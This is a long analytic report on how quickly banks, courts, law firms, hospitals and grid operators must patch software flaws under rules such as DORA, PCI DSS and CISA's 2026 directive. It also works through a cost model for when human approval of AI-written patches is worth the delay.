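Moody's reported in May 2026 that the median time to fix a vulnerability was 69 days in banking and 87 days across all sectors. Attackers took an average of 44 days to exploit a software weakness in 2025, so a typical bank repair came 25 days after the average attack. This comparison is rough because one figure is a mean and the other a median. The sector-wide median also doesn't show whether banks fixed their most dangerous flaws sooner.

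The 44-day figure may already be out of date for some flaws. Models now help attackers turn a newly published patch into a working exploit within hours, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's *Proposed Financial Services Cyber And AI Guidance* (2026). Attackers can find the flaw by comparing the old code with the new, so a patch's release can put banks at risk until they install it. The average time to exploitation can still be weeks because attackers don't bother with every flaw.

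US government agencies now have to patch much faster than the typical bank does. A June 2026 directive from the country's cybersecurity agency, CISA, gives civilian federal agencies as little as three days to patch the highest-risk vulnerabilities, according to ABA Banking Journal's *With AI threats, CISA offers agencies guidelines for patching software vulnerabilities* (2026). The deadline depends on factors such as whether the system is exposed to the public and whether an attacker could take full control of it. Banks can use the directive as a benchmark for their most urgent cases, though it doesn't bind them.

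### What the rules require of people

The legal role of a person varies considerably across three sets of rules. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires financial firms to record, test, assess, approve, implement and verify all changes to their systems. Technical standards that the European Commission adopted in 2024 add that the function approving a change must be independent of those requesting and implementing it. EU law already allows a form of after-the-fact audit for urgent patches, because in an emergency a firm with adequate safeguards can install a change first and assess and approve it afterwards.

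Under the same standards, firms must run automated vulnerability scans at least weekly on systems that support critical or important functions, and should use automated tools to identify available patches where possible. They must also review source code with static tests, which read the code, and dynamic tests, which run it. Each firm sets its own deadlines for installing patches and must have a procedure for escalating any it will miss.

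The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) applies to organisations that handle card data, usually through their contracts. Version 4.0.1, from 2024, requires them to install patches for critical vulnerabilities within one month of release. They must also review custom software for flaws before releasing it, either manually or with automated tools. If the review is manual, the reviewer must know secure coding and must not have written the code, and management must approve the result. An automated review does not require a second human reader. Either way, authorised parties must give documented approval before the change goes live.

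New York's cybersecurity regulation for financial firms, Part 500, is less specific about individual changes. As amended in 2023, it requires automated scans, manual review of systems that the scans don't cover, and timely repairs that prioritize the riskiest flaws. A qualified internal or external party must carry out a penetration test every year, and could presumably use an agent to do it. The firm's highest-ranking executive and its chief information security officer must sign an annual statement that the firm complied, or an acknowledgment that it did not, but the rule does not specify who must approve each patch.

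| Rule | Task | What it asks for | Is a human explicitly required? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DORA standards | Normal change | Approval by an independent function | Not in those words |
| DORA standards | Emergency change | Safeguards, then approval after installation | Not in those words |
| PCI DSS | Manual code review | A reviewer other than the author, and management approval | Yes |
| PCI DSS | Automated code review | A search for flaws before release | No |
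| PCI DSS | Change to a live system | Documented approval by authorised parties | Implied |
| Part 500 | Repairing flaws | Timely repair, riskiest first | No |
| Part 500 | Annual statement | Two senior officers' signatures | Yes |

Regulators wrote the approval rules with human approvers in mind, so a bank that let a model approve patches would be taking a legal risk. Under a safer reading of the rules, a person would approve a narrow class of patches in advance, such as updates to one library that pass a fixed set of tests. The installer could then apply each qualifying patch without a new signature. Whether a supervisor would accept this probably depends on how narrow the class is and whether a team independent of the patch writers controls the tests.

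### What supervisors have asked for since Mythos

The European Central Bank (ECB) made the most specific demand. In a letter dated 7 July 2026, *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats*, the head of its supervisory board (Buch, 2026) told the large banks the ECB supervises to submit an action plan by 31 October. Each plan had to explain how the bank would speed up patching, improve monitoring and check its suppliers, and had to specify responsibilities, resources and dates. To free up staff, the ECB postponed an annual IT questionnaire from September to February 2027.

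The letter sets no deadline for individual patches. It supports AI-based scanning if the bank first assesses the benefits and risks and keeps adequate safeguards and human oversight. It doesn't define that oversight, so the wording alone would allow a bank to review every finding or only a sample. Buch recommends change procedures for installing patches that allow rapid, risk-based repairs while keeping systems stable, but leaves the bank to decide who approves each change.

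The order also covered the European units of JPMorgan Chase, Goldman Sachs, Citigroup and Morgan Stanley, according to *ECB tells banks* (Pape, 2026). CNA's *ECB tells banks to bolster AI cyber defences* reported that these units' US parents had access to Mythos Preview, but euro-zone banks did not at the time. Many banks therefore had to plan for attacks by models that they couldn't test against their own systems.

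British authorities preferred persuasion. Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, called the ECB's warning sensible but said his own approach was "not about issuing edicts". In May, the FCA, Bank of England and Treasury had suggested in a joint statement that firms consider automated defences that could match the speed of AI-driven attacks. In June, the Cross Market Operational Resilience Group (CMORG), in which the authorities and financial firms work together, issued voluntary guidance. According to A&O Shearman's *CMORG guidance on frontier AI and cyber resilience* (2026), it anticipates that firms may have to cut repair times from weeks to days, and in some cases hours. The guidance also tells firms to balance rapid patching against the effect on their services.

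*ECB tells banks to speed tech fixes as AI shrinks the clock* (Pape, 2026) reported that US regulators had set no formal expectations by late May. But New York's financial regulator sent firms a letter that month recommending a robust cybersecurity programme as the best preparation, according to Deloitte, which quotes it. More recently, US regulators have been asking banks how they monitor autonomous agents, limit their authority and shut them down, according to Cybernews. These questions concern the banks' own agents as well as attackers' agents.

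Australia's prudential regulator, APRA, warned in June that decisions by foreign governments could cut banks off from the AI providers they depend on, according to *When machines attack* (Crisanto, Currat and Yong, 2026), a paper from the Financial Stability Institute in Basel. One such cutoff was under way at the time. On 12 June, a US export-control directive led Anthropic to disable Mythos 5 and a related public model for foreign users, and the US government lifted the restriction on 1 July. A non-US bank that relied on either model to check patches would have needed people or another system to do the work for nearly three weeks.

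Crisanto and colleagues find that most authorities are applying existing rules to the new threat rather than writing separate ones for AI. For banks that make greater use of autonomous systems, they recommend adding inventories and activity logs, limits on access to tools and data, reliable ways to stop an agent, and human approval for high-impact actions. In *Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Canada's banking regulator, OSFI, also recommends human oversight of high-impact decisions. The FCA lists human approval for higher-risk actions among the controls that help firms use models well.

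Deciding which actions count as high-impact can be difficult. A change to the live payment system is easy to classify as high-impact, as is a scan of a copy of the parser in a sealed environment as low-impact, but a patch to an internal reporting tool is harder, especially if the tool shares a database with the payment system. The FCA's review is weaker evidence than a trial would be, because it summarises what firms reported and doesn't measure how many errors their reviewers caught. It introduces no new rules or expectations.

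Supervisors have increased pressure on banks since the ECB's October deadline. *ECB finds cyber and ICT weaknesses at most EU banks* (Walker, 2026) reports that the ECB's latest annual review found deficiencies at 92% of banks and that nearly three-quarters received poor scores. These results cover banks' technology and cyber risk in general, so they don't show how well the new action plans are working.

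In November, the UK's financial regulators proposed more detailed guidance on cyber resilience. The guidance would create no new rules, but the head of the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises UK banks, said operational and cyber resilience would carry much more weight in supervision, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *UK Regulators Sharpen Expectations For Firms On Cyber Risk And Resilience* (2026). The consultation runs until 26 February 2027, according to LBC's *Financial regulators clarify cyber resilience expectations as threats grow*. The regulators also published non-binding practices for AI-related threats. They are concerned that the time between the discovery of a vulnerability and an attack is shrinking, according to Financial News' *UK regulators warn AI is shrinking the time firms have to patch* (2026).

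UK supervisors can examine whether an individual senior manager took reasonable steps to protect the firm, and A&O Shearman said in a November article that it expects the new guidance to shape that judgment. A manager who let agents install patches would want a record of why the tests were adequate, but might have to explain the delay if they insisted on approving every patch instead.

The Bank of England will include advanced AI threats in its 2027 operational resilience stress test, according to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026). The Bank is also preparing a separate exercise on how authorities would respond to several cyber incidents at once. That exercise is particularly relevant to shared software, because one flaw could force many banks to patch or shut down the same service on the same day.

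### Faster patching and controlled change

OSFI warns that frequent patching can raise the risk of outages. UK Finance (2026), which represents the UK's banks, also mentions limits on testing and "change fatigue" among staff. Banks have reason to take these concerns seriously after Knight Capital's losses and the CrowdStrike outage.

A bank could keep its usual schedule and install more patches each time, but a larger batch is more likely to contain a fault. If each patch has an independent 1% chance of breaking something, a batch of 10 has about a 10% chance of containing at least one fault, and a batch of 50 about 40%. Installing the 50 patches separately would produce the same number of faults on average, but staff could see which patch caused each one and remove only that patch. But at one patch a week, the last flaw would stay open for almost a year. The bank therefore needs smaller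 and more frequent changes, which are hard to arrange if each one requires a meeting and an outage.

According to Crisanto and colleagues, the Institute of International Finance, an industry association, argues for patching outside the usual maintenance periods and for more tolerance of planned downtime, which it wants people to see as responsible security practice. This is sensible where an hour's planned interruption prevents a break-in, but customers may object if they can't make payments. A&O Shearman points out that some emergency measures can also disrupt an important service beyond the level that UK rules expect a firm to stay within. A bank that shuts down a payment service to protect it may then have to justify the shutdown to its regulator.

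The best way to reduce this conflict is to sort patches by risk before choosing how to approve them. Buch's letter gives priority to internet-facing systems, followed by others such as cloud and critical internal systems. Suppose the example bank has one urgent patch for an internet-facing login server and 300 for internal systems that attackers would struggle to reach. It could use its emergency procedure for the login server, with a small staged rollout and a review afterwards, and install the other patches gradually. But attackers can chain flaws, so a flaw on an internal system might be the second step in an attack that starts at the login server. The bank would have to check for such links before postponing a repair.

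Removing an approval step helps only if approval causes the delay. The FCA suggests that firms look for bottlenecks in validation, engineering, patch testing, emergency change controls and gathering evidence that a repair worked. If the parser patch spends ten days in testing and one day waiting for a signature, automating the signature saves at most one day out of eleven. Faster tests would save more and might also catch faults that the person signing would miss.

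### Smart contracts

The balance is different for smart contracts, the blockchain programs that LucidScan searched. On many blockchains, nobody can edit a contract's code after deployment unless its designers provided a way to replace it. A theft can also be permanent, because usually no bank or court can reverse a transaction. If the example bank's parser were a contract with no upgrade mechanism, finding the missing length check after deployment would be of little use, except as a warning to move the money before an attacker stole it.

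Some designers therefore include a switch that pauses the contract, or let it direct users to a newer version of the code. Both make repair possible but create a new target, since whoever controls the switch or the upgrade could freeze or steal the funds. Owners often require several people to sign an upgrade, or impose a waiting period during which users can withdraw. Like a bank's human controls on change, these safeguards trade speed for oversight. During a two-day waiting period, for example, an attacker who has found the flaw can still exploit it.

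The evidence from 2026 supports searching contracts by machine before deployment, but not relying on machines alone, since even LucidScan missed more than half of the confirmed flaws in its contest. Automatic repair deserves less trust here than in ordinary software, where many patches that pass the tests are still wrong. Operators can roll back a faulty patch on a payment server, but a faulty contract may lose its funds before anyone can replace it. Prior approval is therefore most valuable just before deployment, when an independent auditor can still stop the release.

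## Law firms, courts, hospitals and infrastructure

Law firms, courts and hospitals buy most of their software, so they often depend on a supplier to write patches and sometimes to install them. They also face harm that is harder to reverse than most payment errors, such as the exposure of an informant's name or a wrong dose of a drug.

### The breach of the US federal courts

Lawyers file documents in US federal courts through CM/ECF, and the public reads court records through a linked site, PACER. In August 2025 the judiciary acknowledged sophisticated and persistent attacks on the system (U.S. Courts, *Cybersecurity Measures Strengthened in Light of Attacks on Judiciary's Case Management System*, 2025). Most of the documents are public, but some are sealed, including some indictments and arrest warrants, according to Misra and Satter's *US federal court filing system breached in sweeping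 cyberattack, Politico reports* (2025). The attackers had access to sealed records for years, according to Bloomberg Government's *Russian Hackers Lurked in US Courts for Years, Took Sealed Files*.

The attackers who breached the federal courts' case system used weaknesses similar to those behind a breach in 2020, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Courts Speed Up Plans for New Case System After Cyber Attacks* (2026). Leiserson (2025), in *What to Make of the U.S. Federal Court Breach(es)*, suggests that the courts left such weaknesses in place for five years because removing the intruders would probably have meant a long shutdown of a system that every federal court uses daily, and the thefts in 2020 seemed limited. The courts apparently chose to add monitoring while they planned a replacement. Leiserson infers this from testimony and press reports, and thinks the choice may have been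 reasonable until the attackers began taking more.

The courts already knew the system was weak, so an agent that found flaws faster would not have solved this problem. Judge Amy St. Eve had told lawmakers that many of the judiciary's systems no longer met modern security standards and were difficult to maintain. Each district runs its own copy of CM/ECF, and no single official could order a repair to all of them. Leiserson suggests giving the judiciary's central technology chief the power to impose security measures on every copy.

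The courts resorted to *compensating measures*, which reduce the risk from a flaw while it remains unpatched. In July 2025, the federal court in southern Florida ordered lawyers to file sealed criminal documents on paper, according to Bloomberg Government's *Foreign Hackers Said to Access Sealed National Security Cases*. In September, more than 20 courts issued orders that let lawyers file sealed documents electronically but barred anyone from viewing them electronically, according to Bloomberg Government's *Judiciary Restricts Access to Sealed Records After Cyber Hack* (2025). Such measures depend on people applying them consistently. After the 2020 breach, courts defined "highly sensitive documents" differently, according to Bloomberg Government's *Federal Courts Said to Suffer Hack Similar to Earlier Breach*. A document that one court kept on paper might therefore have gone into the electronic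 system at another.

The judiciary has since brought the replacement forward by two to three years. It could cost $800 million, and the courts are temporarily raising PACER fees to pay for it, according to *PACER Fees Will Rise To Fund Cyber Defense Upgrades* (Eslinger, 2026).

### Software that courts cannot patch

Courts had even less control over C-Track, a case-management platform run by subsidiaries of Thomson Reuters. An intruder took court files from it in March 2026. Thomson Reuters discovered the breach on 30 June and announced it in September, according to Help Net Security's *Thomson Reuters reveals breach that exposed U.S. and Canadian court records* (2026). The breach affected courts in at least 12 US states, the US Virgin Islands and Canada, and may have exposed sealed records. It happened in the company's own cloud, where the courts couldn't install patches and needed permission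 to test the system with an agent. Thomson Reuters has not explained how the intruder got in, so outsiders can't tell whether a better search for flaws would have helped.

A court or law firm in this position has to rely on its supplier contracts for protection. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises the Stakes for Cyber Risk and Security Vulnerabilities*, guidance from the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, recommends that companies revisit these agreements. Useful terms would set a deadline for urgent patches, allow independent testing and require prompt notice of a breach.

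In October 2026, a security incident at BAE Systems IT, a supplier to the courts, stopped the service that sends notices for every federal bankruptcy court (CNA, *US federal bankruptcy court operations disrupted by cybersecurity incident*). Courts in at least 14 states reported delays, temporary procedures or postponed proceedings (Cybernews, *Cyberattack throws US bankruptcy courts into chaos nationwide*, 2026). The service was running again by 29 October, two weeks after the courts announced the outage (Russ, *US Bankruptcy Noticing System Back Up After Cyber Event*, 2026).

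A failed patch could take a court's computer system offline. But judges can often extend deadlines missed during an outage, so a court should accept more risk of downtime to quickly repair a flaw that exposes sealed files. Emergency hearings, such as those on bail, cannot wait, so a court needs a way to hold them without the system.

### What an automated search may read in a law firm

There is little direct evidence on how reliably agents find flaws in legal software. Few if any law firms or courts have published a true positive rate, and results from other sectors may not carry over. The most damaging flaws in a firm's document system are likely to involve who is allowed to see which file. These are logic bugs, which are hard to confirm automatically.

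Suppose a law firm advises two companies bidding for the same factory. An *information barrier* stops each team of lawyers from opening the other's files, but the document system's search page shows everyone the titles of matching files, including one called "Final offer, £42 million". Nothing crashes and the files stay locked, so an agent would recognise the vulnerability only if it knew about the barrier and understood that a title can reveal a client's secret. Once someone at the firm has stated that neither team may see the other's file titles, a machine can test this with two dummy accounts.

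Law firms also face a threat from attackers who lack the most advanced models. Above the Law's *What Lawyers Need to Know About Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) describes a test in which eight small, cheap models each detected a flaw that Mythos Preview had found in the FreeBSD operating system. The testers gave the models the relevant code, which made the task much easier than searching a whole system. However, attackers can also learn roughly where to look from a newly published patch.

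Lawyers' confidentiality duties limit how a firm can use AI to find and fix vulnerabilities. The American Bar Association's model rules, which most US states have adopted in some form, require lawyers to make reasonable efforts to prevent unauthorised disclosure of client information. The association's Formal Opinion 512 (2024) adds that lawyers need a client's informed consent before entering such information into a generative AI tool that learns from what users enter, and that a standard clause in the client's contract is not enough. The opinion mainly concerns tools for legal work, but a security agent that sends client files to an AI company's servers raises the same problem.

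A law firm can avoid most of the risk of exposing client documents by controlling what the agent sees. The agent doesn't need any client documents to examine the document system's code, and the firm can test the running software on a copy filled with invented client data. Testing the live system is riskier because an agent may open a real file to prove that a vulnerability gives it access. Crash reports and logs can also contain text from client documents, so someone should remove that text before the firm sends them to a supplier.

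A live test may need authorisation from several people. The supplier must agree if it hosts the software, and the head of IT can authorise access to the firm's own machines. Neither can waive a client's confidentiality, so the firm's general counsel or the lawyers responsible for the client must decide whether the agent may encounter client files. If any files are under seal, the court's order governs who may see them. Lowenstein Sandler recommends clear rules on who may use AI tools, how staff pass on security findings and when a finding triggers a duty to disclose.

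### Hospitals and medical devices

Delays in health care can be fatal. ARPA-H's *Challenge showcases AI's power to secure America's health care*, an announcement from the US government's health research agency, says that ransomware attacks on US health care have risen by 300% in a decade. The attacks divert patients, which the announcement links to worse outcomes, including an 81% increase in cardiac arrest cases. It gives no source for the 81%, and some of the increase may be patients whom the attacked hospital would otherwise have treated.

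A bad patch can also harm patients, and so can a good one installed at the wrong time. Suppose an infusion pump copies a drug's name from a network message without checking the name's length, the same mistake as in the bank's parser. Installing the patch requires restarting the pump, which would interrupt a drug that is keeping up a patient's blood pressure. An automatic installer could wait until the pump reports being idle. But a nurse may only have paused the pump to change a bag, so someone on the ward has to confirm that no patient is using it.

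A patch that shortens overlong names to 20 letters would stop the memory error, but it would also make two drugs whose names begin with the same 20 letters look identical on the screen. A pharmacist might notice this kind of fault, which a fuzzer would miss. CSET's researchers consider human oversight essential for validating safety-critical code.

Hospitals usually can't change a pump's software themselves, so the manufacturer writes and tests the patch. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) generally does not review routine security patches before manufacturers release them. This avoids a long wait, but it means the manufacturer's own testing is often the last check of the code before a hospital receives it.

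FDA guidance from 2016 sets timescales for fixing flaws in medical devices that pose an unacceptable risk to patients. A manufacturer can avoid a separate reporting requirement if it tells customers within 30 days of learning of the flaw and distributes a tested repair within 60. It must also belong to a group that shares security information and know of no deaths or serious injuries from the flaw. Since 2023, US law has also required makers of new internet-capable devices to plan for regular patches, and for faster ones when a flaw is critical. An agent that writes a patch in an hour would help a manufacturer meet the 60-day limit only if testing on the device does not take up most of that time.

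ARPA-H joined the AI Cyber Challenge in March 2024 and committed $20 million to prizes and to putting the technology into use. The competition's systems worked on open-source code, which many medical products contain, but they could not patch a pump whose code the manufacturer keeps secret. The agency's UPGRADE programme, announced in 2024, addresses hospitals' needs more directly. It funds detailed software models of hospital equipment. Automated systems can look for flaws and test repairs on these models before anyone touches a device, but staff would still have to find time to install the repairs.

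### Power stations and other control systems

A power station may run for months between planned outages. Its operators can't restart the controller of a running turbine without risking a shutdown, so they install patches during a *maintenance window*, when the equipment is already off. A finished patch may therefore wait months for the next window.

Compensating measures matter more here than in most offices. If the turbine's controller lacks the length check, engineers can keep the turbine running and put a filter between the controller and the rest of the network to discard overlong messages. The filter needs testing, just as a patch does, because it could hide an alarm from the operators if it also discards valid messages. An engineer who plugs a laptop directly into the controller bypasses the filter. Old controllers can crash when they receive an unexpected message, so an agent should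 search for vulnerabilities on a spare unit or a copy.

CIP-007, North America's mandatory security standard for the larger parts of the electricity grid, requires owners to check at least every 35 days whether their suppliers have released security patches that apply to their systems. Within 35 days of that check, owners must either install each applicable patch or write a dated plan to reduce the risk without it. A patch released just after one check could therefore wait about 70 days before the owner installs it or writes a plan. If the owner needs longer than the plan allows, a designated senior manager or that manager's delegate must approve the extension.

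An agent could do much of the assessment, which is largely a matter of comparing a list of patches with a list of equipment, but deciding whether a filter is safe for five months takes someone who knows the plant. The standard also has a gap for automated discovery. Its 35-day periods run from the supplier's patch, so they do not begin when an agent finds a flaw that the supplier has not patched.

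### CISA's patching deadlines

The US cybersecurity agency's June 2026 directive starts from the flaw and its surroundings instead. CISA (2026) tells federal agencies to repair high-risk flaws quickly and leave low-risk ones for later. The deadline depends on four questions:

- Is the flaw on CISA's list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited?
- Can strangers reach the machine over a public network?
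- Can attackers reliably automate the attack?
- Would a successful attack give them total or only partial control?

The deadlines below come from *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree*, published by CERT/CC, a vulnerability-coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University. "Check" means staff must also look for signs of a break-in.

| Publicly reachable | Automatable | Control | Not on the exploited list | On the exploited list |
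|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Partial | Next major upgrade | 14 days |
| No | No | Total | Next major upgrade | 14 days |
| No | Yes | Partial | 60 days | 14 days |
| No | Yes | Total | 60 days | 3 days and check |
| Yes | No | Partial | 60 days | 14 days |
| Yes | No | Total | 14 days | 3 days and check |
| Yes | Yes | Partial | 14 days | 3 days |
| Yes | Yes | Total | 3 days | 3 days and check |

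Suppose a federal agency runs a payment parser on a public server, and the parser has a flaw that attackers could exploit automatically. The agency has 14 days to patch the flaw if it only lets attackers crash the parser, but three days if it lets them take over the machine. Taking the machine off the public network extends the three-day deadline to 60 days, and Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* confirms that such measures can change the deadline. Once the takeover flaw is on the exploited list, however, disconnecting the machine no longer extends the deadline.

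A three-day deadline rules out waiting for a weekly change meeting, so an agency needs an approver on call or rules approved in advance. But when staff must check for a break-in, CISA's guidance is to collect evidence, including the contents of the machine's memory, before patching. An automatic installer that restarted the machine immediately could erase the only trace of an attacker. Under the guidance, staff have up to 24 hours to collect the evidence and install the critical patches, and should report on the investigation within 72 hours.

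Agencies have 180 days from 10 June to start meeting the deadlines, according to ExecutiveGov. That period ends on 7 December 2026. Cloud suppliers to the government must adopt matching rules by the same date, according to FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves them.

The directive binds only civilian executive branch agencies, so it doesn't cover the federal courts, whose filing system was among the government's best-known security failures. According to AFCEA, CISA strongly encourages states and infrastructure operators to follow the directive, but a hospital or power company that did so would still have to reconcile the deadlines with patient care and maintenance windows.

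### The Gold Eagle clearing house

Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directed the Treasury and other agencies to form a clearing house for flaws that affect many sectors. AI companies and infrastructure operators take part voluntarily. The clearing house is meant to coordinate searches, validate the flaws found and set priorities for repairs. It launched on 14 July as Gold Eagle, according to Steptoe's *Gold Eagle AI-Powered Vulnerability Coordination and Remediation Platform Takes Flight* (2026).

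According to SecurityWeek, one aim is to reduce duplicate searches. That would spare maintainers some duplicate reports. But a combined list of unpatched flaws would be very valuable to an attacker, so its operators would have to guard it well.

The White House's *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative for Unprecedented Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026) says that the initiative's clearing house has begun receiving and prioritising flaws. It doesn't report the number of findings, the error rate or the number of patches, so outsiders can't yet judge whether Gold Eagle works. The order doesn't specify whether a person must validate each finding. It also doesn't let the clearing house install patches on private systems, so each system's owner still decides whether to install them.

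The order also directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including advanced AI models where appropriate. But a rural hospital can't hire 1,000 contractors, as Bank of America did, to deal with the models' findings. For small organisations, tested patches from a supplier would probably be more useful than a long list of candidate findings from a model.

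### The EU Cyber Resilience Act

The EU puts more of the responsibility on manufacturers. The Cyber Resilience Act covers network-connected hardware and software and requires manufacturers to assess security risks from design through maintenance, according to Mondaq's *What Next-Gen AI Tools Mean For European And US Cybersecurity*. Most of its duties apply from December 2027, but its reporting duty took effect on 11 September 2026. The Act excludes medical devices because they have their own EU rules.

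A manufacturer that learns of an actively exploited vulnerability in its product must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days of a repair or other remedy becoming available. "Actively exploited" means there is reliable evidence that an attacker has used the flaw on a system without the owner's permission, so a flaw that an agent finds in a laboratory does not trigger the duty. But if a manufacturer receives 500 machine-written reports and one contains evidence of a real attack, someone has to spot it quickly, and a triage backlog that was once only inconvenient could now lead to a late warning.

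The Act also encourages a form of supervision with veto by requiring products, where suitable, to install security updates automatically by default while letting users postpone them or opt out. Its introductory text exempts products for professional networks from this default, especially in industrial settings where an automatic update could interfere with operations.

The EU's AI Act may also apply to this work. Lund, a lawyer quoted in the International Bar Association's *Intersection of frontier AI and cybersecurity requires vigilance from in-house teams*, thinks that security tools scanning critical infrastructure will almost certainly count as high-risk under the Act, which would make human oversight mandatory. Lund may be overconfident, because according to the Act's introductory text, components used solely for cybersecurity should not count as safety components. Lund expected the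 duties to begin in August 2026, but the EU has since postponed them to December 2027.

### The sectors compared

The last column of this table combines legal requirements with practical questions, such as who controls the software and who knows whether a restart is safe.

| Sector | Worst result of a bad patch | Worst result of delay | Who must approve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banks | Large losses from wrong payments or trades | Theft, or a long payments outage | Authorised staff independent of the patch's author |
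| Law firms | Client files open to the wrong people | Theft of privileged documents | The supplier for its code, the head of IT for installation, and the client's lawyers for any access to files |
| Courts | Sealed records made public, or case records altered | An informant exposed to retaliation | Each court, or the supplier if it hosts the system; a judge for access to sealed files |
| Hospital IT | Staff unable to read records during treatment | A ransomware attack that diverts emergency patients | IT staff, with ward managers agreeing the time |
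| Medical devices | A wrong dose, or a device that stops | An attacker interfering with treatment | The manufacturer for the patch, and clinical staff for the time of installation |
| Power and industrial control | A blackout, damaged equipment or injuries | The same harm, caused by an attacker | The plant's operators; on the larger North American grid, a senior manager or delegate for extensions |

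## When human approval can be removed

Some patches need a person's approval, however harmful the delay, because a law, contract or court order requires it. For other patches, an organisation can compare the losses that approval prevents with the losses it causes by leaving a flaw open for longer.

### A rule for a single patch

Suppose a patch for the bank's payment software has passed its automatic tests and is ready to install. Whether the bank should wait for a reviewer depends on seven quantities:

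- *p*, the chance that the patch is harmful, meaning that it would cause a serious loss once installed
- *q*, the share of harmful patches that review catches
- *B*, the loss from a harmful patch
- *h*, the chance per day that an attacker exploits the flaw while it stays open
- *T*, the number of days that review adds
- *E*, the loss from a successful attack
- *c*, the cost of the review itself

(In the earlier formula for bad patches, *c* was the reviewer's catch rate, which is *q* here.)

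If the bank installs the patch at once, its expected loss from a harmful patch is p·B. Review reduces this to p·(1 − q)·B, but adds an expected loss of h·T·E from attacks during the wait, plus the cost c. Prior approval therefore pays when:

p·q·B > h·T·E + c

The figures in this example are invented. Let p = 2%, q = 50%, B = $5 million, h = 0.1%, E = $20 million and c = $2,000. Then:

value of review: 0.02 × 0.5 × $5,000,000 = $50,000

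cost of a five-day review: 0.001 × 5 × $20,000,000 + $2,000 = $102,000

cost of a one-day review: 0.001 × 1 × $20,000,000 + $2,000 = $22,000

Review saves the bank more than it costs only if it takes less than 2.4 days. A one-day review leaves the bank $28,000 better off per patch than no review, while a five-day review costs about twice what it saves. A bank with slow approvals should therefore try to speed them up before it removes them.

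If the bank can notice a fault and roll back to the old version quickly, B might fall to $500,000. Review would then be worth only $5,000, which is less than it costs even if it takes only one day.

Human review could still be worth the cost if a reviewer were on call to finish it within half an hour, since the total cost would be about $2,400. That turnaround may be realistic for some patches. Leano says that Xint's approach often needs less than 30 minutes of human time per fix, including a check afterwards. This is a vendor's claim, but it suggests that most of a five-day review is spent waiting for someone to read the patch.

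### What the rule assumes

The rule approximates the chance of an attack during the wait as h·T, which is accurate only when h·T is small. If h is the same every day, the exact chance is 1 − (1 − h)ᵀ. At 0.1% a day for five days, the approximation gives 0.5% and the exact formula gives 0.499%. At 5% a day for 30 days, the approximation gives an impossible 150%, while the exact chance is 79%.

The rule also assumes that every harmless patch works. The payment-only patch would break this assumption, because it does no damage but leaves the parser open to overlong refunds. If one harmless patch in five failed this way, installing patches five days sooner would save roughly $80,000 instead of $100,000. Review would also be worth more than the rule implies, because a reviewer who noticed the failure could get the flaw properly fixed. On the other hand, the rule leaves out the good patches that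 reviewers wrongly reject and the time a flaw stays open while someone rewrites a rejected patch.

B and E are often different kinds of loss, which can make them hard to compare. A bad patch usually stops a service, while an attack may expose secrets. Ioannidis, Pym and Williams base their economic model of patch timing on this trade-off between availability and confidentiality. A law firm might accept a day without its document system to avoid a small chance of a leak, and so set E much higher than B.

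### Waiting for other people to find the faults

Beattie, Arnold and colleagues (2002), in *Timing the Application of Security Patches for Optimal Uptime*, compared similar risks to work out when an administrator should install a supplier's patch. In their model, the chance that a patch is bad falls over time, because other users install it and report any problems. The chance of a break-in rises as attackers learn about the flaw. The administrator should install the patch as soon as:

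chance of a bad patch × cost of recovery + cost of installing ≤ chance of a break-in × cost of a break-in

If installation and review cost nothing and review catches every harmful patch, both rules compare p·B with h·T·E. But in the 2002 model the bank learns that a patch is bad from other people's experience, while in the approval rule it learns this from a reviewer.

Beattie and colleagues examined 112 patches from 1999 to 2001 and found that suppliers later revised or withdrew 20 of them (18%). Half of those problems emerged within 17.5 days. They suggested installing patches after 10 or 30 days, when the rate of new problems dropped. They acknowledged in a footnote that the delay would be much less effective if everyone followed their advice.

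That advice doesn't help with a patch an agent wrote for the bank's own software. Nobody else will install it first, so p stays the same however long the bank waits. If the patch sits in a queue for five days before a one-hour review, only the review makes the bank safer.

### How likely an attack is on a given day

Attackers exploit a small share of flaws. Google's threat researchers saw attacks on only 0.23% of the vulnerabilities disclosed in the first eight months of 2026, according to Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026). VulnCheck counts more broadly, and its *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) reports 495 newly exploited flaws in the first half of the year, equal to 1.4% of the CVE records published in that period.

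Garrity's figures give a rough value for h. About 200 of roughly 35,000 new records (495/0.014) joined VulnCheck's list within 31 days of publication, which is about 0.6% in the first month, or 0.02% a day. The bank's own risk from a typical flaw is lower, because VulnCheck counts attacks on any target.

For a few flaws, the risk is far higher. An AI agent found one such flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software, and Google saw one group of attackers exploit it within four days of disclosure and five more groups within seven days. The table shows how long a review can take before it is no longer worthwhile. Except for h and B, it uses the same invented figures as before.

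| Daily chance of attack (h) | Cost of each day's delay | Longest review that pays, B = $5 million | Longest review that pays, B = $500,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02% | $4,000 | 12 days | 18 hours |
| 0.1% | $20,000 | 2.4 days | 3.6 hours |
| 1% | $200,000 | 5.8 hours | 22 minutes |
| 5% | $1,000,000 | 69 minutes | 4 minutes |

The risk is also concentrated soon after disclosure, according to data from the security company Rapid7 reported in *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (Pogorelec, 2026). If a public flaw has a 3% chance of attack over 30 days, the average is 0.1% a day. If 71% of that risk falls in the first week, the daily chance that week is about 0.3%. A one-day review would then cost about $63,000, more than the $50,000 it is worth.

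Attacks appear to come more slowly in Garrity's data, where the median time between a flaw's publication and the first evidence of an attack is 80 days, down from 120 in 2025. The two companies probably track different sets of flaws. VulnCheck's set includes flaws first attacked months or years after publication, which raise the median.

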